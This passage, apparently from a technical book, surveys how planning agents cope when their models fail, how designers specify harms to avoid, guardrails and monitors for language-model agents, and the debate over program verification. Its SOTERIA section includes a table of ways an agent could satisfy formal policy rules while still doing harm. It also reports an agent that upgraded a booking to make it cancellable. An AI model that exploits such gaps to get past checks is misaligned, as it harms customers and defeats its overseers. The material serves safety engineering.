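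The agent can still gather evidence. Suppose a working server has a 2.3% chance of failing to accept each copy, independently of the others, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the server is off for good. The probability that it is off rises to about 4% after one failed attempt, 65% after two, and 99% after three. These figures depend heavily on independence, since a temporary fault could also cause three failures in a row.

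Designers can make such an assumption testable by adding a deadline. "The transfer succeeds within three attempts" is a safety property, and the third failure refutes it. But this claim is stronger than the original assumption, so it will sometimes be false when the original is true. With the figures above, a working server would violate it about once in 82,000 tasks. The delivery robot built by Fichtner and colleagues uses a similar limit when travelling to an office. After a timeout, it stops waiting for the journey to succeed.

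## What should an agent do when its model has failed?

When an agent finds that something has gone wrong, the simplest response is to replan from the state it now observes, using the same domain model. Ciolek and colleagues ask why a system would "keep reasoning about the same model" after events have proved that model wrong.

Their objection matters most when the same failure will happen again. If a lock stops the disk agent from deleting the file, the attempt leaves the state unchanged, so the planner returns the same plan and the agent repeats it for as long as the lock lasts. The failure can also affect later tasks. If copy has just destroyed one file, an agent with an unchanged model will still treat copy as safe for the next one.

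However, a model can be wrong about one result and right about nearly everything else. Suppose a gripper drops one block in a hundred, and the block always lands unharmed on the table. A robot that replans after each drop needs about 10.1 attempts on average to pick up ten blocks, and the designer never has to list dropping as an outcome. Replanning is hard to improve on when failures are rare and the agent can reverse them, but it works much less well when a failure is permanent. In the tests by Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát, replanning usually failed when platforms could disappear under the agent.

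The agent could also change the model slightly before it replans. After two failed deletions, for instance, it could remove the "delete" action from the model, and the planner would then return "compress". But this works only if someone has decided in advance how the model should change.

### Several models, each with its own goal

Ciolek and colleagues have the designer make these decisions before the agent starts. In their method, multi-tier planning, the designer writes several models of the same system and gives each one its own goal. The models share facts, actions and preconditions, and differ only in the outcomes they list. One model ranks below another if it allows every execution the higher one allows, and possibly more. The ranking must have a single top model, which has the most assumptions, and a single bottom model. Lower models usually have less ambitious goals, because an agent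 can guarantee less when more can go wrong.

The planner produces a policy for each model. The agent starts with the top model and follows its policy. If an action has a result that this model doesn't allow, the agent steps down to the highest model that does allow it and pursues that model's goal. A triggering state for a model is a state in which the agent may have to start using that model. The set of policies is a solution if, under each model, the policy reaches that model's goal from every triggering state for the model.

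This condition makes the policies depend on each other, because the actions in the higher policies determine where the lower ones may have to take over. A higher policy can't include an action that might leave a lower policy with no way to reach its goal.

### Why the corridor robot walks

The corridor robot mentioned earlier shows how this works. The robot has to get from one end of a corridor to the other, which takes two actions if it walks and one if it runs. The designer writes three models:

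| Model | Walking one cell | Running the whole way | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Succeeds | Succeeds | Reach the far end without a scratch |
| Middle | Succeeds, perhaps with a scratch | Succeeds, perhaps with a scratch | Reach the far end unbroken |
| Bottom | As in the middle model, or scratches the robot without moving it | As in the middle model, or breaks the robot | Be at the start, unbroken, for servicing |

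In the top model, running is a strong plan and the shorter one. But running may break the robot, an outcome that only the bottom model includes. Running fails the condition because a broken robot is in a triggering state for the bottom model, and no policy can get it back to the start unbroken.

Walking meets it. At worst, the robot ends up scratched and in the same place as before. If that place is the start, it has already reached the bottom goal. If it is the middle of the corridor, the robot can walk back, trying again whenever it fails to move. (This last policy is strong-cyclic, so it relies on fairness.)

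The robot moves more slowly because of an outcome that appears only in the most pessimistic model. Adding a rare disaster to the bottom model therefore restricts what the agent does even when everything is going well. If walking could also break the robot, however rarely, the problem would have no solution unless the designer chose a bottom goal that a broken robot could meet.

The method also depends on the agent noticing when to step down. Suppose the robot already has a scratch when it starts. A new scratch changes nothing the robot can observe, so everything it sees is still possible under the top model. The robot can walk to the far end, but it never reaches the top goal and never has a reason to switch to an easier one. Ciolek and colleagues found that this version of the problem has no solution. It becomes solvable again if the designer drops the requirement about scratches from the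 top goal.

### Planning for failures without relying on them

To find all the policies at once, Ciolek and colleagues translate the models into a single planning problem. In outline, each step goes like this:

1. The agent takes an action, which has the outcomes listed in the current model plus one extra outcome, "something else may have happened".
2. If the extra outcome occurs, the planner must use a second version of the action, which has the outcomes from all the models.
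3. Bookkeeping actions work out the highest model that allows the result. The agent then either carries on with its current model or steps down.
4. The agent finishes when it reaches the goal of the model it is using at that point.

The planner treats the first version of each action as fair and the second as unfair. If both were fair, every failure would have to happen eventually, so a policy could have the agent repeat an action until it failed, step down, and then reach an easier goal. Because the second version is unfair, the planner must prepare for failures but can't count on them.

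The number of facts the translation adds is proportional to the number of models, and the number of actions it adds grows with the square of the number of models. In 2020, Ciolek and colleagues knew of only one ready-made planner that accepted both fair and unfair actions. That planner took about 600 seconds to produce a 29-state controller for the corridor, so the test didn't show that the method scales, although it did show that it works.

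### Stepping back up

The corridor robot can only step down to a lower goal, and it keeps that goal even if the cause of the failure goes away. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues, 2014), which inspired this method, also allows recovery to a higher goal.

The main example is a warehouse where robots collect products for customers' orders. The top goal is to keep delivering complete orders, which requires every product to be in stock eventually and every storage slot to work. The next goal is to deliver orders with at least one product in stock. The lowest goal is to move products from the supply area into storage, which requires only that the robots can travel reliably between the two.

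The system runs all the controllers side by side and follows the highest one whose model still fits what has happened. After stepping down to a lower controller, it can try at any time to build a new controller for the next level up. This is difficult because the system has stopped tracking the state in the higher model and must infer it from the lower one. In one simulation, a robot with no location sensor moved east twice, then failed to pick up a product because wheel slip had left it where it started. A new top-level controller could begin by trying to put something down, because the result would show whether the robot was at the unloading place.

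D'Ippolito and colleagues also require that a higher controller never do anything that the controllers below it wouldn't do. This makes stepping down easy. Ciolek and colleagues say it also rules out their corridor example. They also allow models that aren't ranked against each other, such as one with a weak gripper and one with a slippery floor. If a failure fits both, the agent has to guess between them, and if it guesses wrong, it can't switch to the other model and has to step down again.

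### Several goals, one model

An agent may also need to change its goal because of good or bad luck, even when its model is right. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2025) starts with one model and a list of increasingly difficult goals, where achieving any goal also achieves all the easier ones. At every moment, the agent's strategy guarantees the hardest goal that it can. Without giving up that guarantee, it also keeps the hardest possible further goal within reach. If a lucky outcome makes it possible to guarantee this further goal, the strategy does so from then on.

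In the paper's example, a robot must clean Office D, should preferably also clean Lab II, and ideally should clean the lab first. The building manager can close the gates to the lab at any time. If the robot went to the lab first, it might get locked in and never reach the office, so it takes the route through the other offices, cleans Office D, and then cleans the lab if the gates are still open. A best-effort strategy for the office alone could stop after cleaning it, and a best-effort strategy for both rooms could get the robot locked in the lab.

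Such a strategy always exists. The worst-case time to find it grows with the size of the model and the goals in the same way as for a single goal. The number of separate problems grows with the square of the number of goals, so ten goals give ten single problems and 45 pairs. De Giacomo and colleagues call the overhead minor, but they base this on the complexity analysis and report no running times. The pairs may take much longer than the single problems, because the algorithm has to track progress towards two goals at once.

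This strategy offers no protection against an unlisted outcome. *Effective Approach to LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Multi-Tier Environments*, by Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, covers the converse case of one goal and several models. In its example, a robot delivers packages in a building where a child has keys to some of the doors, and each model gives the child more keys than the one before. There is always a strategy that is best-effort in every model at once, and the paper's algorithm finds one in time that grows linearly with the number of models. De Giacomo and colleagues expect that their method for several goals could also be extended to several models.

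### Repairing the model during a run

All these methods need someone to write the alternatives in advance. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead repairs a robot's controller after an assumption has failed. In one case, a robot carries a cup between two tables and must never take an empty cup into a certain area. Its controller is based on the assumption that the cup can become full or empty only while it is on a table. Then the cup becomes empty while the robot is carrying it towards that area.

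The repair has four steps:

1. A language model writes a description of the workspace and the current controller in ordinary English.
2. Given these descriptions, the task and the failed assumption, the language model proposes new skills. For the cup, one such skill takes the robot back the way it came, so that it can put the cup down and wait for someone to fill it.
3. A formal checker adds the skills to the specification and relaxes the failed assumption just enough to allow what happened. It then tests whether some controller can guarantee the task.
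4. If none can, the program turns the checker's analysis into feedback, for example that a new skill would drive the robot into an obstacle. The language model then tries again, for up to five rounds.

Meng and colleagues tested this three times on each of 12 failed assumptions, and it produced a valid repair in 35 of the 36 runs. It succeeded in 20 runs without the English descriptions and in 26 without the feedback. They used o1-preview, a language model from 2024, so current models would probably need less help.

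An older repair method without a language model took 144 seconds on average in the smallest workspace, compared with 92 for the new method. In the three larger workspaces, it never finished within the 3,000-second limit. Without the limit, it ran for more than five hours on one problem before running out of memory. The comparison slightly favours the new method because its language model ran on faster, better-optimised hardware and software.

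The checker makes it reasonable to use an unreliable source of ideas, because a bad proposal wastes time but doesn't reach the robot unless it passes the check. However, the checker assumes that each new skill will work as described. If the robot is too wide for the new route, the repair can pass and still fail in the workspace. The relaxed assumption also covers only the change the robot has just observed. After this repair, the specification allows for a cup that becomes empty on the way, but not for one that falls.

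A repair program may have many ways to relax an assumption. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, discuss a controller that gives two devices turns on a shared connection, assuming that nobody ever locks the connection. Then someone locks it. An earlier repair method dropped the assumption, and also had to drop the rule against granting access while the connection is locked. Georgescu and colleagues point out that weakening the assumption to say that the connection is always eventually unlocked would have preserved every guarantee. In all five of their case studies, their method found repairs that kept all the original guarantees.

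The repaired controller assumes that the lock will eventually end, but observing one lock gives no evidence of this. The assumption is attractive because it makes the proof work, and they warn that engineers sometimes choose assumptions for this reason. If the lock is permanent, the controller will wait forever, while a cruder repair might have led someone to look for the cause.

### Below the weakest model

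The bottom model in a multi-tier plan also has a finite list of outcomes. The corridor robot's bottom model doesn't allow for the robot breaking while it walks. If this happens, none of the three models fits, and the robot has no policy to switch to. The guarantee therefore still assumes that every outcome is on the bottom model's lists, although these are longer than the top model's.

D'Ippolito and colleagues fill this gap with an automatically generated level below all the others, in which any action can lead to any state. No observation can contradict it, so the system never runs out of models. But the goal at this level is "true", which holds whatever happens, and its controller allows any action at any time. Because this model covers every outcome, it can't guarantee anything useful, as with the disk model that listed all sixteen states.

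The designer still has to decide what the agent should do when only this level is left. The agent could stop, hand control to a person, or retreat to a safer state.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping requires no plan, which is an advantage when the agent can't trust its model. But stopping is safe only if nothing that happens while the agent waits can cause serious harm. An underwater vehicle that stops in a shipping lane may be hit, and the simulated F-16 that circled with its landing gear up eventually ran out of fuel.

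For the disk agent, the result depends on when it stops:

| When the agent stops | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| Before it starts copying | The file is safe, but the disk stays full and other programs can't save their data |
| Halfway through a transfer that removes the original piece by piece | Each machine has part of the file, and the server may discard its part as an unfinished transfer |
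| After locking the file, but before deleting it | The file is safe, but a colleague can't save any edits |

In the second case, stopping can destroy the file. Finishing the transfer is probably the best way to save it, even though the agent has just discovered that copy removes the original.

A person may know something that the model leaves out, such as how to recover the missing pieces from the server. But people take time to respond, so handing over to them works only if the agent can keep things stable while it waits. In the warehouse, the robots keep pursuing the lowest goal until an engineer can fix the problem. Frequent alarms also make people less attentive, especially if most of the alarms come from sensor errors.

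Retreating is useful when the present state is dangerous and a better one is nearby, but it relies on actions described by the model that has just failed. For instance, the disk agent could copy the file back from the server, but the copy command might remove the remote file and then fail in the same way. A retreat is more reliable if it uses different actions from the one that went wrong and someone has tested them under similar conditions.

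An agent that gives up too easily also misses goals it could have achieved. *R-HTN* (2026), a paper on planning agents that can refuse to carry out a task, reports that agents that changed their plans achieved an average of 4 to 4.5 goals out of five, while nonadaptive agents achieved 2 to 2.5. Neither kind violated the rules about which states to avoid. This is good evidence for looking for another plan when the agent knows which states are forbidden, but weaker evidence for doing so when the agent's model leaves out the danger.

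Designers can also arrange the work so that stopping does less harm. If the disk agent writes the compressed file to a second disk and checks it before removing the original, it can stop at any point before the removal without losing the file.

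## What does it take to prove that an agent will avoid harm?

Stopping or refusing a task makes sense only if some harms are worse than leaving the task undone, and the designer has to tell the planner which harms those are. Weld and Etzioni (1994) worked out an early way to do this in *The First Law of Robotics*, named after Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of their examples, which closely resembles the disk agent, a program told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files that it never backed up to tape.

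### Bans and clean-up duties

Weld and Etzioni add two kinds of constraint to an ordinary planning problem. A "dont-disturb" constraint requires that a condition that holds at the start still hold after every action in the plan. A "restore" constraint requires only that the condition hold again at the end. For example, an agent may uncompress old mail files to search them, as long as it compresses them again afterwards.

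Bans take priority over the goal, and the goal takes priority over clean-up duties. The agent must therefore refuse to free the disk if it can do so only by destroying files, but it will carry out an order even if it must leave a file uncompressed to do so. Unlike a best-effort strategy, this ordering gives the designer an agent that will leave the disk full rather than destroy a file.

A ban protects only what is intact at the start. If one private file is already readable by everyone, the agent doesn't have to fix it, but it must not expose any others. Under this definition, bans can never contradict each other, and doing nothing satisfies all of them as long as only the agent changes the world.

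The planner checks each action before adding it to the plan, by comparing every effect of the action with every ban. Suppose the ban is that each file must stay on the disk unless it is on tape. Deleting *paper.tex* would then break the ban if the file isn't on tape. The planner has four possible responses:

1. **Disavow** the threat, if the effect was already true at the start.
2. **Confront** it, if the effect occurs only under some condition, by making sure that the condition is false when the agent acts.
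3. **Evade** it by satisfying the ban another way, here by copying the file to tape first.
4. **Refuse** to use the action, and look for a different one.

Each comparison is quick, but avoiding harmful actions may force the planner to search much longer for a plan. The planner first finds a plan for the goal, then adds actions to restore whatever that plan disturbed, and gives up on anything it can't restore. It may therefore leave a mess that a different plan for the same goal would have avoided.

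*Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies a similar ban, under which a condition must stay false throughout the plan. Its planner learns during the search which states inevitably lead to that condition, so it can abandon them early.

These checks make the search for a safe plan practical, but Weld and Etzioni state that their method assumes:

- The agent has complete and correct information about the start state.
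- Nothing except the agent changes the world.
- Each action is indivisible and has one, completely predictable result.
- The description of each action lists every change it makes to the facts in the model.

Each of the five gaps in the disk model violates at least one of these assumptions. Weld and Etzioni leave open how to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

### Keeping the ban and losing the file

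For the disk agent, "never lose the file" becomes a ban on making both *present* and *copied* false. Weld and Etzioni's planner allows only one result per action, so suppose copying always succeeds in the model. Deleting the file would break the ban unless *copied* is true, so the planner puts copy first. The resulting plan, "copy, delete", satisfies the ban in every state it passes through.

If the real copy is truncated, the agent still passes through those states and deletes the only complete version. It never breaks the ban as the designer wrote it. The planner checked the ban against a description of copying that left out truncation.

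### Why harm is harder than a goal

Planning languages keep descriptions short by assuming that an action changes only the facts listed in its effects. Leaving a side effect out of the description therefore amounts to stating that the action doesn't have it.

Under this convention, omissions cause fairly minor problems for goals. The planner can prove that a plan reaches its goal only if the listed effects make the goal true, so if the designer leaves out a useful effect, the planner may miss a plan that would have worked. To prove that a plan obeys a ban, the planner only has to check that no listed effect breaks it. If the designer leaves out a harmful effect that would break the ban, the planner accepts the plan, and the proof succeeds because of the omission.

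In the example of the container moving along the quay, the designer could add a fact *injured*, which is false at the start, and ban any plan that makes it true. If no action lists *injured* among its effects, every plan provably satisfies the ban, including one that drives the container through a crowd. The ban is right, but the proof doesn't show that the agent will avoid injuring people, because the model leaves out the injuries its actions can cause.

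Side effects missing from an agent's model can also stop it from reaching its goal, for instance when one action undoes something that a later action needs. The task then fails, and somebody is likely to notice. However, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) point out in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that side effects often don't stop the agent from finishing its task, which makes them hard to identify at design time. One robot vacuum cleaner ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. Another caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor in South Korea, a problem that emerged only once the product was in use in Asia.

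An agent may also observe a side effect without recognising it as harm. It might see the scratch it left on a wall and have no reason to avoid leaving another. The designer therefore needs both a fact that describes the damage and a constraint that forbids it. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that incomplete objectives of this kind may become an important problem for symbolic planners as well.

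One remedy is to penalise side effects in general rather than forbid them one by one. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) define side effects by how they affect other agents' ability to act, and look for plans that minimise them. The designer then doesn't have to foresee every bad result of a plan, but the planner can still count only the changes that its model represents. If a truck leaks oil wherever it drives and the model has no fact for oil, the planner will treat a long route through a nature reserve as changing only the truck's position.

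Designers sometimes leave known outcomes out of a model to make planning faster. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (2019) considers agents that have to stop and replan when an ignored outcome occurs, which can be dangerous in some states. It recommends adding detail to the model in the states that lead to these risky ones, because detail added only in the risky states comes too late. This works only for outcomes that the designer knew about and chose to leave out.

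### SOTERIA: checking plans, then checking calls

Agents built on language models act by calling tools, such as a function that cancels an airline booking. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system of the same name that verifies such an agent's plan before the agent calls any tool, then checks each call as the agent proposes it.

The system works from two kinds of specification. A *tool contract* sets a precondition on a tool's input and a postcondition on its output. A payment tool's contract, for example, may require a positive amount as input and a confirmation number as output. A *policy rule* constrains the sequence of calls. One rule allows the agent to cancel a reservation only after checking that nobody has flown any part of it.

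A language model drafts both, using the written policy and the tools' documentation. People then correct the drafts and check the policy clause by clause to make sure every rule the system can enforce about changes to the data has a formal counterpart. This took He and colleagues a few hours for each of three sets of tasks and produced 98 rules in total.

For each request, the language model writes a plan with branches, and an automated prover checks three things:

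1. Every call meets its tool's precondition.
2. The plan can't get stuck partway.
3. Every path through the plan obeys the policy rules.

In one example, the plan looks up a reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked, and cancels the reservation if that was within the last 24 hours. The prover rejects this plan because it never checks whether anyone has flown. The language model receives the error and tries again, up to eight times. Plans can't contain loops, so they end after a bounded number of steps, as strong plans do. But they may end by refusing the request.

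Splitting the work into small procedures that the prover has already checked makes the proof much easier. With a library of these procedures, 65 of 68 airline plans passed, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

The language model that carries out the plan can still depart from it. A monitor therefore checks each proposed call together with the earlier calls and blocks it if the sequence would break a rule. The agent receives the reason for the block and can find what to do instead in the plan. When the task ends, the monitor also checks for required steps the agent has not completed, such as reading a file back after writing it.

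He and colleagues tested the system on 207 tasks with four language models. It committed no violations with any model, while no other method avoided violations on more than 93% of tasks. The table gives results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6. Except in the second column, a task counts only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule.

| Tasks | No guardrail, violations ignored | No guardrail | Best other guardrail | SOTERIA |
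|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail (114) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents (43) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

The gains on customer service are large, partly because the unguarded agent often gathered all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human. On the file tasks, though, the agent completed fewer tasks with SOTERIA than without rule enforcement. SOTERIA's advantage was also smaller when the airline tasks were repeated with GPT-5.4-mini and three planning retries instead of eight. Over five runs, SOTERIA averaged 50.8% and the best rival 48.0%, a difference within the margin of error, although SOTERIA again had no violations.

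The monitor, not the proof, brings violations to zero, because an agent can ignore a verified plan. With verified plans and no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini still committed 12 violations on the airline tasks, compared with 13 when the plans were unverified.

### When a tool breaks its contract

The monitor blocks a bad call and lets the agent continue, but it aborts the whole run if a tool returns a result that breaks the tool's postcondition. Suppose the agent cancels a reservation and the tool returns one that is still active. The prover assumed, when it checked the rest of the plan, that the cancellation would work. With that premise false, nothing it proved about the later steps can be trusted. (A network timeout is different. It counts as a failed call, and the agent may try again.)

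This is the successor check from execution monitoring, followed by the strictest possible response. That response is reasonable because SOTERIA has no second set of contracts to fall back on, but the monitor checks the result only after the tool has acted. If the agent cancels a booking and the refund tool then violates its contract, the customer may be left with neither a seat nor a refund.

The monitor also relies on what the tool reports. If a copying tool returns "complete" for a truncated file, the result satisfies the tool's contract and the run continues.

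### What 100% conformance covers

He and colleagues call a run conformant if every call met its precondition and the record of calls satisfied every rule. The monitor enforces those same rules, so the 100% figure shows that the monitor works, but not that the rules are sufficient. While auditing their results, He and colleagues found that some rules were wrong and others were missing, and fixed them.

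The published list still leaves room for harm:

| Policy in words | What the formal rule requires | A way to conform and do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one | The amount is one or the other | Pay $100 each for a delay |
| Cancel only recent, insured or business-class bookings, or flights the airline cancelled | An earlier check or lookup showed that one of these applied | Upgrade to business class, look up the booking again, then cancel it |
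| Read a file back after writing it, to verify it | The agent later reads the same file | Read a truncated file and carry on |
| Don't delete common data files | The file's extension isn't one of six | List the folder, then delete *paper.tex* |

The second row resembles a real run in which an unguarded agent upgraded a booking to business class to make it cancellable, which He and colleagues describe as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. SOTERIA would have stopped that run because the agent never checked for flown flights and didn't look up the booking again after the upgrade. An agent that did both, and found that nobody had flown, could have cancelled the booking without breaking either cancellation rule. The last row is a version of an example that Weld and Etzioni gave 32 years earlier.

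A designer can close each of these holes after seeing it, and people reviewing 98 short rules will find problems that they would miss in thousands of lines of code. The result also depends on the contracts, and He and colleagues state that their proofs assume these describe the tools faithfully. If cancelling a booking also wipes the customer's loyalty points and the contract doesn't mention it, a run that cancels the booking still conforms.

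### Safety contracts for robots

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, deal more directly with hazards that no rule covers. They observe that checking constraints catches what an engineer thought of and is "structurally blind to everything else". Their system, SafeGate, has a language model look for hazards before the robot makes a plan. The model checks the command, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving, each for four kinds of hazard: physical, psychological, operational and consequential (harm that the result of the action causes later).

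SafeGate then matches each hazard to a human-written template. If a hazard has no template, SafeGate won't authorise the task until somebody writes one. It also refuses tasks with severe hazards that nobody can prevent, and requests missing information that it classifies as critical.

For an authorised task, the templates become a *task safety contract* with three parts. Invariants must hold throughout, guards must hold before particular actions, and abort conditions must never become true. For a robot carrying hot coffee, an invariant might be that the cup stays upright, a guard that the recipient is ready before the robot lets go, and an abort condition that a child comes within reach. The system checks the plan against the contract and permanently halts the robot if it breaks the contract during the run.

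In a benchmark of 230 commands, SafeGate authorised 92.8% of the safe ones and none of the 100 unsafe ones. Two constraint-based systems authorised 26% and 39% of the unsafe commands. GPT-4o by itself also authorised none of the unsafe commands, but it authorised only 51.8% of the safe ones. In separate simulations, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks.

The gate did well on the benchmark, but the benchmark tested only the decision to authorise a command, not the contracts. Obi and colleagues tried the contracts on a real robot but give no figures. By the 3/*n* rule, even with no failures in 100 commands, the failure rate on similar commands could still be as high as about 3%.

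Obi and colleagues limit their definition of safety to *foreseeable* hazardous situations. Within that limit, SafeGate handles missing knowledge better than an ordinary domain model does, because it stops the task when it has no template for an identified hazard, whereas an ordinary model would treat the hazard as absent. But SafeGate can't catch a hazard that the language model fails to identify. Newer models than the GPT-4o used here would probably identify more hazards, but they could still miss some.

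### Settling for a bound on the risk

Sometimes the designer knows that a safeguard is unreliable. For example, a tool that removes personal data from documents will occasionally miss some, so a contract cannot truthfully guarantee that its output contains none. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., June 2026) gives up certainty in such cases. Its monitor calculates an upper bound on the probability that an action breaks the policy, and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

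In their example, an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B and emails it to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B is sensitive with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. Sensitive data leaks if A is sensitive and the redaction fails, or if B is sensitive. If these events are independent, the calculation is:

> 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and then 0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272

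But these events may not be independent. The redaction tool may fail only on sensitive files, which would raise the probability of the first part from 0.09 to 0.1. File B may also be sensitive only when A doesn't leak, so the two risks never overlap. The worst case is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks any action with a risk of 30% or more would stop the email if it used this worst case, but would allow it if it calculated the risk assuming independence.

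The difference can be much larger. Suppose 1.2% of the disk agent's copies are truncated, and its comparison of the two files wrongly reports a match in 1% of runs. If the two errors are independent, the agent loses the file about once in 8,300 runs. If the comparison fails only on truncated copies, it loses the file once in 100 runs.

Finding the exact worst case means searching over every way the events could be related, which takes exponential time. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use an approximation that can overestimate the risk but never underestimate it. On two sets of agent tasks, it took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. It blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was over the limit, and few others. On one of the sets, a method that treated the events as independent blocked only 60% to 70% of the actions over the limit.

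These tests used randomly generated probabilities and compared the approximation with the exact answer for the same model. They show that the calculation is accurate, but not how often real data would leak. To get real probabilities, an engineer has to test each tool on representative documents. The method also assumes that an attacker can't make the tools fail more often, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues leave it to others to check this assumption.

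Without assumptions about independence, risk bounds can become very loose on long tasks. If an agent merges 100 files that each have a 1% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case bound on the chance that the merged file is sensitive is 100%, although the true figure could be as low as 1%. The monitor then has to block the agent or keep asking a person for approval, unless the designer can provide some information about how the risks are related.

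The bound also depends on a description of how each tool moves data. That description is easy to write for a copy command, but agents often write and run their own scripts, which nobody can describe in advance. If a script copies data to a public folder and its description omits that copy, the calculated risk of a leak through that folder is zero.

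## How far do such proofs reach outside the model?

In the 1980s, computer scientists argued about whether anyone could prove that a program works, given the gap between a formal description and the system it describes. Program verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a formal specification. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, traces it to proofs about small programs by Alan Turing, in 1948, and John von Neumann. By the mid-1980s, the US Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on it.

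### Moonrise over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report, since the system was new and Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York. The radar had actually detected the rising moon, which the designers hadn't allowed for.

In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argues that a proof wouldn't have prevented this false alarm. A program and its specification both describe the world using a model, and a proof compares only the two descriptions. If the designers' model of the sky leaves out the moon, so does the specification, and the program can still meet it. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this agreement "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Whether the model fits the world is a separate question, and he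 wrote that nobody had a theory of it.

A specification can also fail to express what its author wants. Smith imagines a program that must find two numbers with a given product. For 14, the author expects 2 and 7, but the program returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification. If the author then rules out 1, the program can still return −1 and −14.

Smith thought proofs had some use. To write one, the author has to spell out the model in detail, and often finds bugs along the way.

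The philosopher James Fetzer was harsher in *Program Verification* (1988), writing that the success of verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". He argued that we can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, and we can learn how it behaves only by experience.

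Ten researchers replied angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They called Fetzer's article irresponsible and dangerous, and said that the field had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that Hoare, one of the field's founders, had aimed at one.

Hoare's best-known statement on the subject is that we can in principle work out all the consequences of executing a program from its text by deduction alone. Barwise (1989) quoted this in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* while trying to settle the dispute, and a reader pointed out that the quotation left out the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that "environment" could mean either the computer's physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. Under the first reading, Fetzer is right. Under the second, the proof is possible, but it is only as useful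 as the model is accurate.

The two sides ended up closer than their letters suggest. Fetzer (1990), in *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*, accepted that proofs give some, though never conclusive, evidence about how a program will perform, and that they should be one method among several. Charlie Martin, who had been arguing with him online, said he disagreed with effectively none of it. Nancy Leveson, who signed the angry letter, later made Smith's point in almost the same words, writing in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

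### Why computers are a favourable case

If everyone agrees that there is a gap between a model and the real system, the important question is how often it causes failures. Barwise defends verification by arguing that all applied mathematics has the same gap, and that computers are easier to model than most things. Engineers understand how a processor works because they built it. So if a proof shows that a program is correct relative to a good model of the computer, the program will very probably compute what it should.

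Barwise distinguished a correct program from a correct computer *system*, meaning one that does its job in the world. To prove a system correct, we also need a model of its surroundings and its users, including what they believe about the program and what they want from it. He thought modelling the solar system was easy by comparison. He also thought many bugs in widely used programs came from situations nobody had anticipated, which a proof about the program alone wouldn't reveal.

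Most domain models describe a planner's surroundings, such as ships, customers, colleagues and remote servers, which nobody built to match the model. The models behind verified software are unusually good, so its record is a rather generous test of how well planning proofs will hold up.

### Sixteen bugs in verified servers

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system stores copies of the same data on several servers, which follow a set of rules, called a protocol, to keep the copies consistent when messages arrive late or a server crashes. These protocols are hard to program correctly, and all three systems came with machine-checked proofs.

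The researchers read the code and specifications, and fed the servers duplicated packets, reordered packets and disk errors. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they checked the other two for it. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erases its old snapshot before saving the new one, so a crash in between loses data |
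| Specification | 2 | The specification doesn't require the server to ignore repeated requests |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool can accept an incorrect program |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

The researchers found no protocol bugs in the systems with proofs, which is impressive because they searched for more than eight months and were looking specifically for such bugs. They found many protocol bugs among the known bugs in mature systems without proofs. On this evidence, the proofs removed a whole class of error.

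The 11 bugs in the connecting code resemble the gaps in the disk model. The snapshot bug is the same mistake the disk agent made, deleting the original too early. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. When a Verdi server restarted and a temporary fault kept it from opening its snapshot file, it treated the snapshot as missing and answered requests as though the earlier operations had never happened. In each of these cases, the proved part relied on false information about the network, the disk or the code around it.

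One bug that is harder to classify crashed a Verdi server when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. A function that builds a list of missing entries ran out of memory. A program had generated that function from verified code, and the proof was valid but didn't cover memory use. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, concludes from the evidence that people don't find bugs in verified code. That is true of the properties that the proofs cover, but not of others such as memory use.

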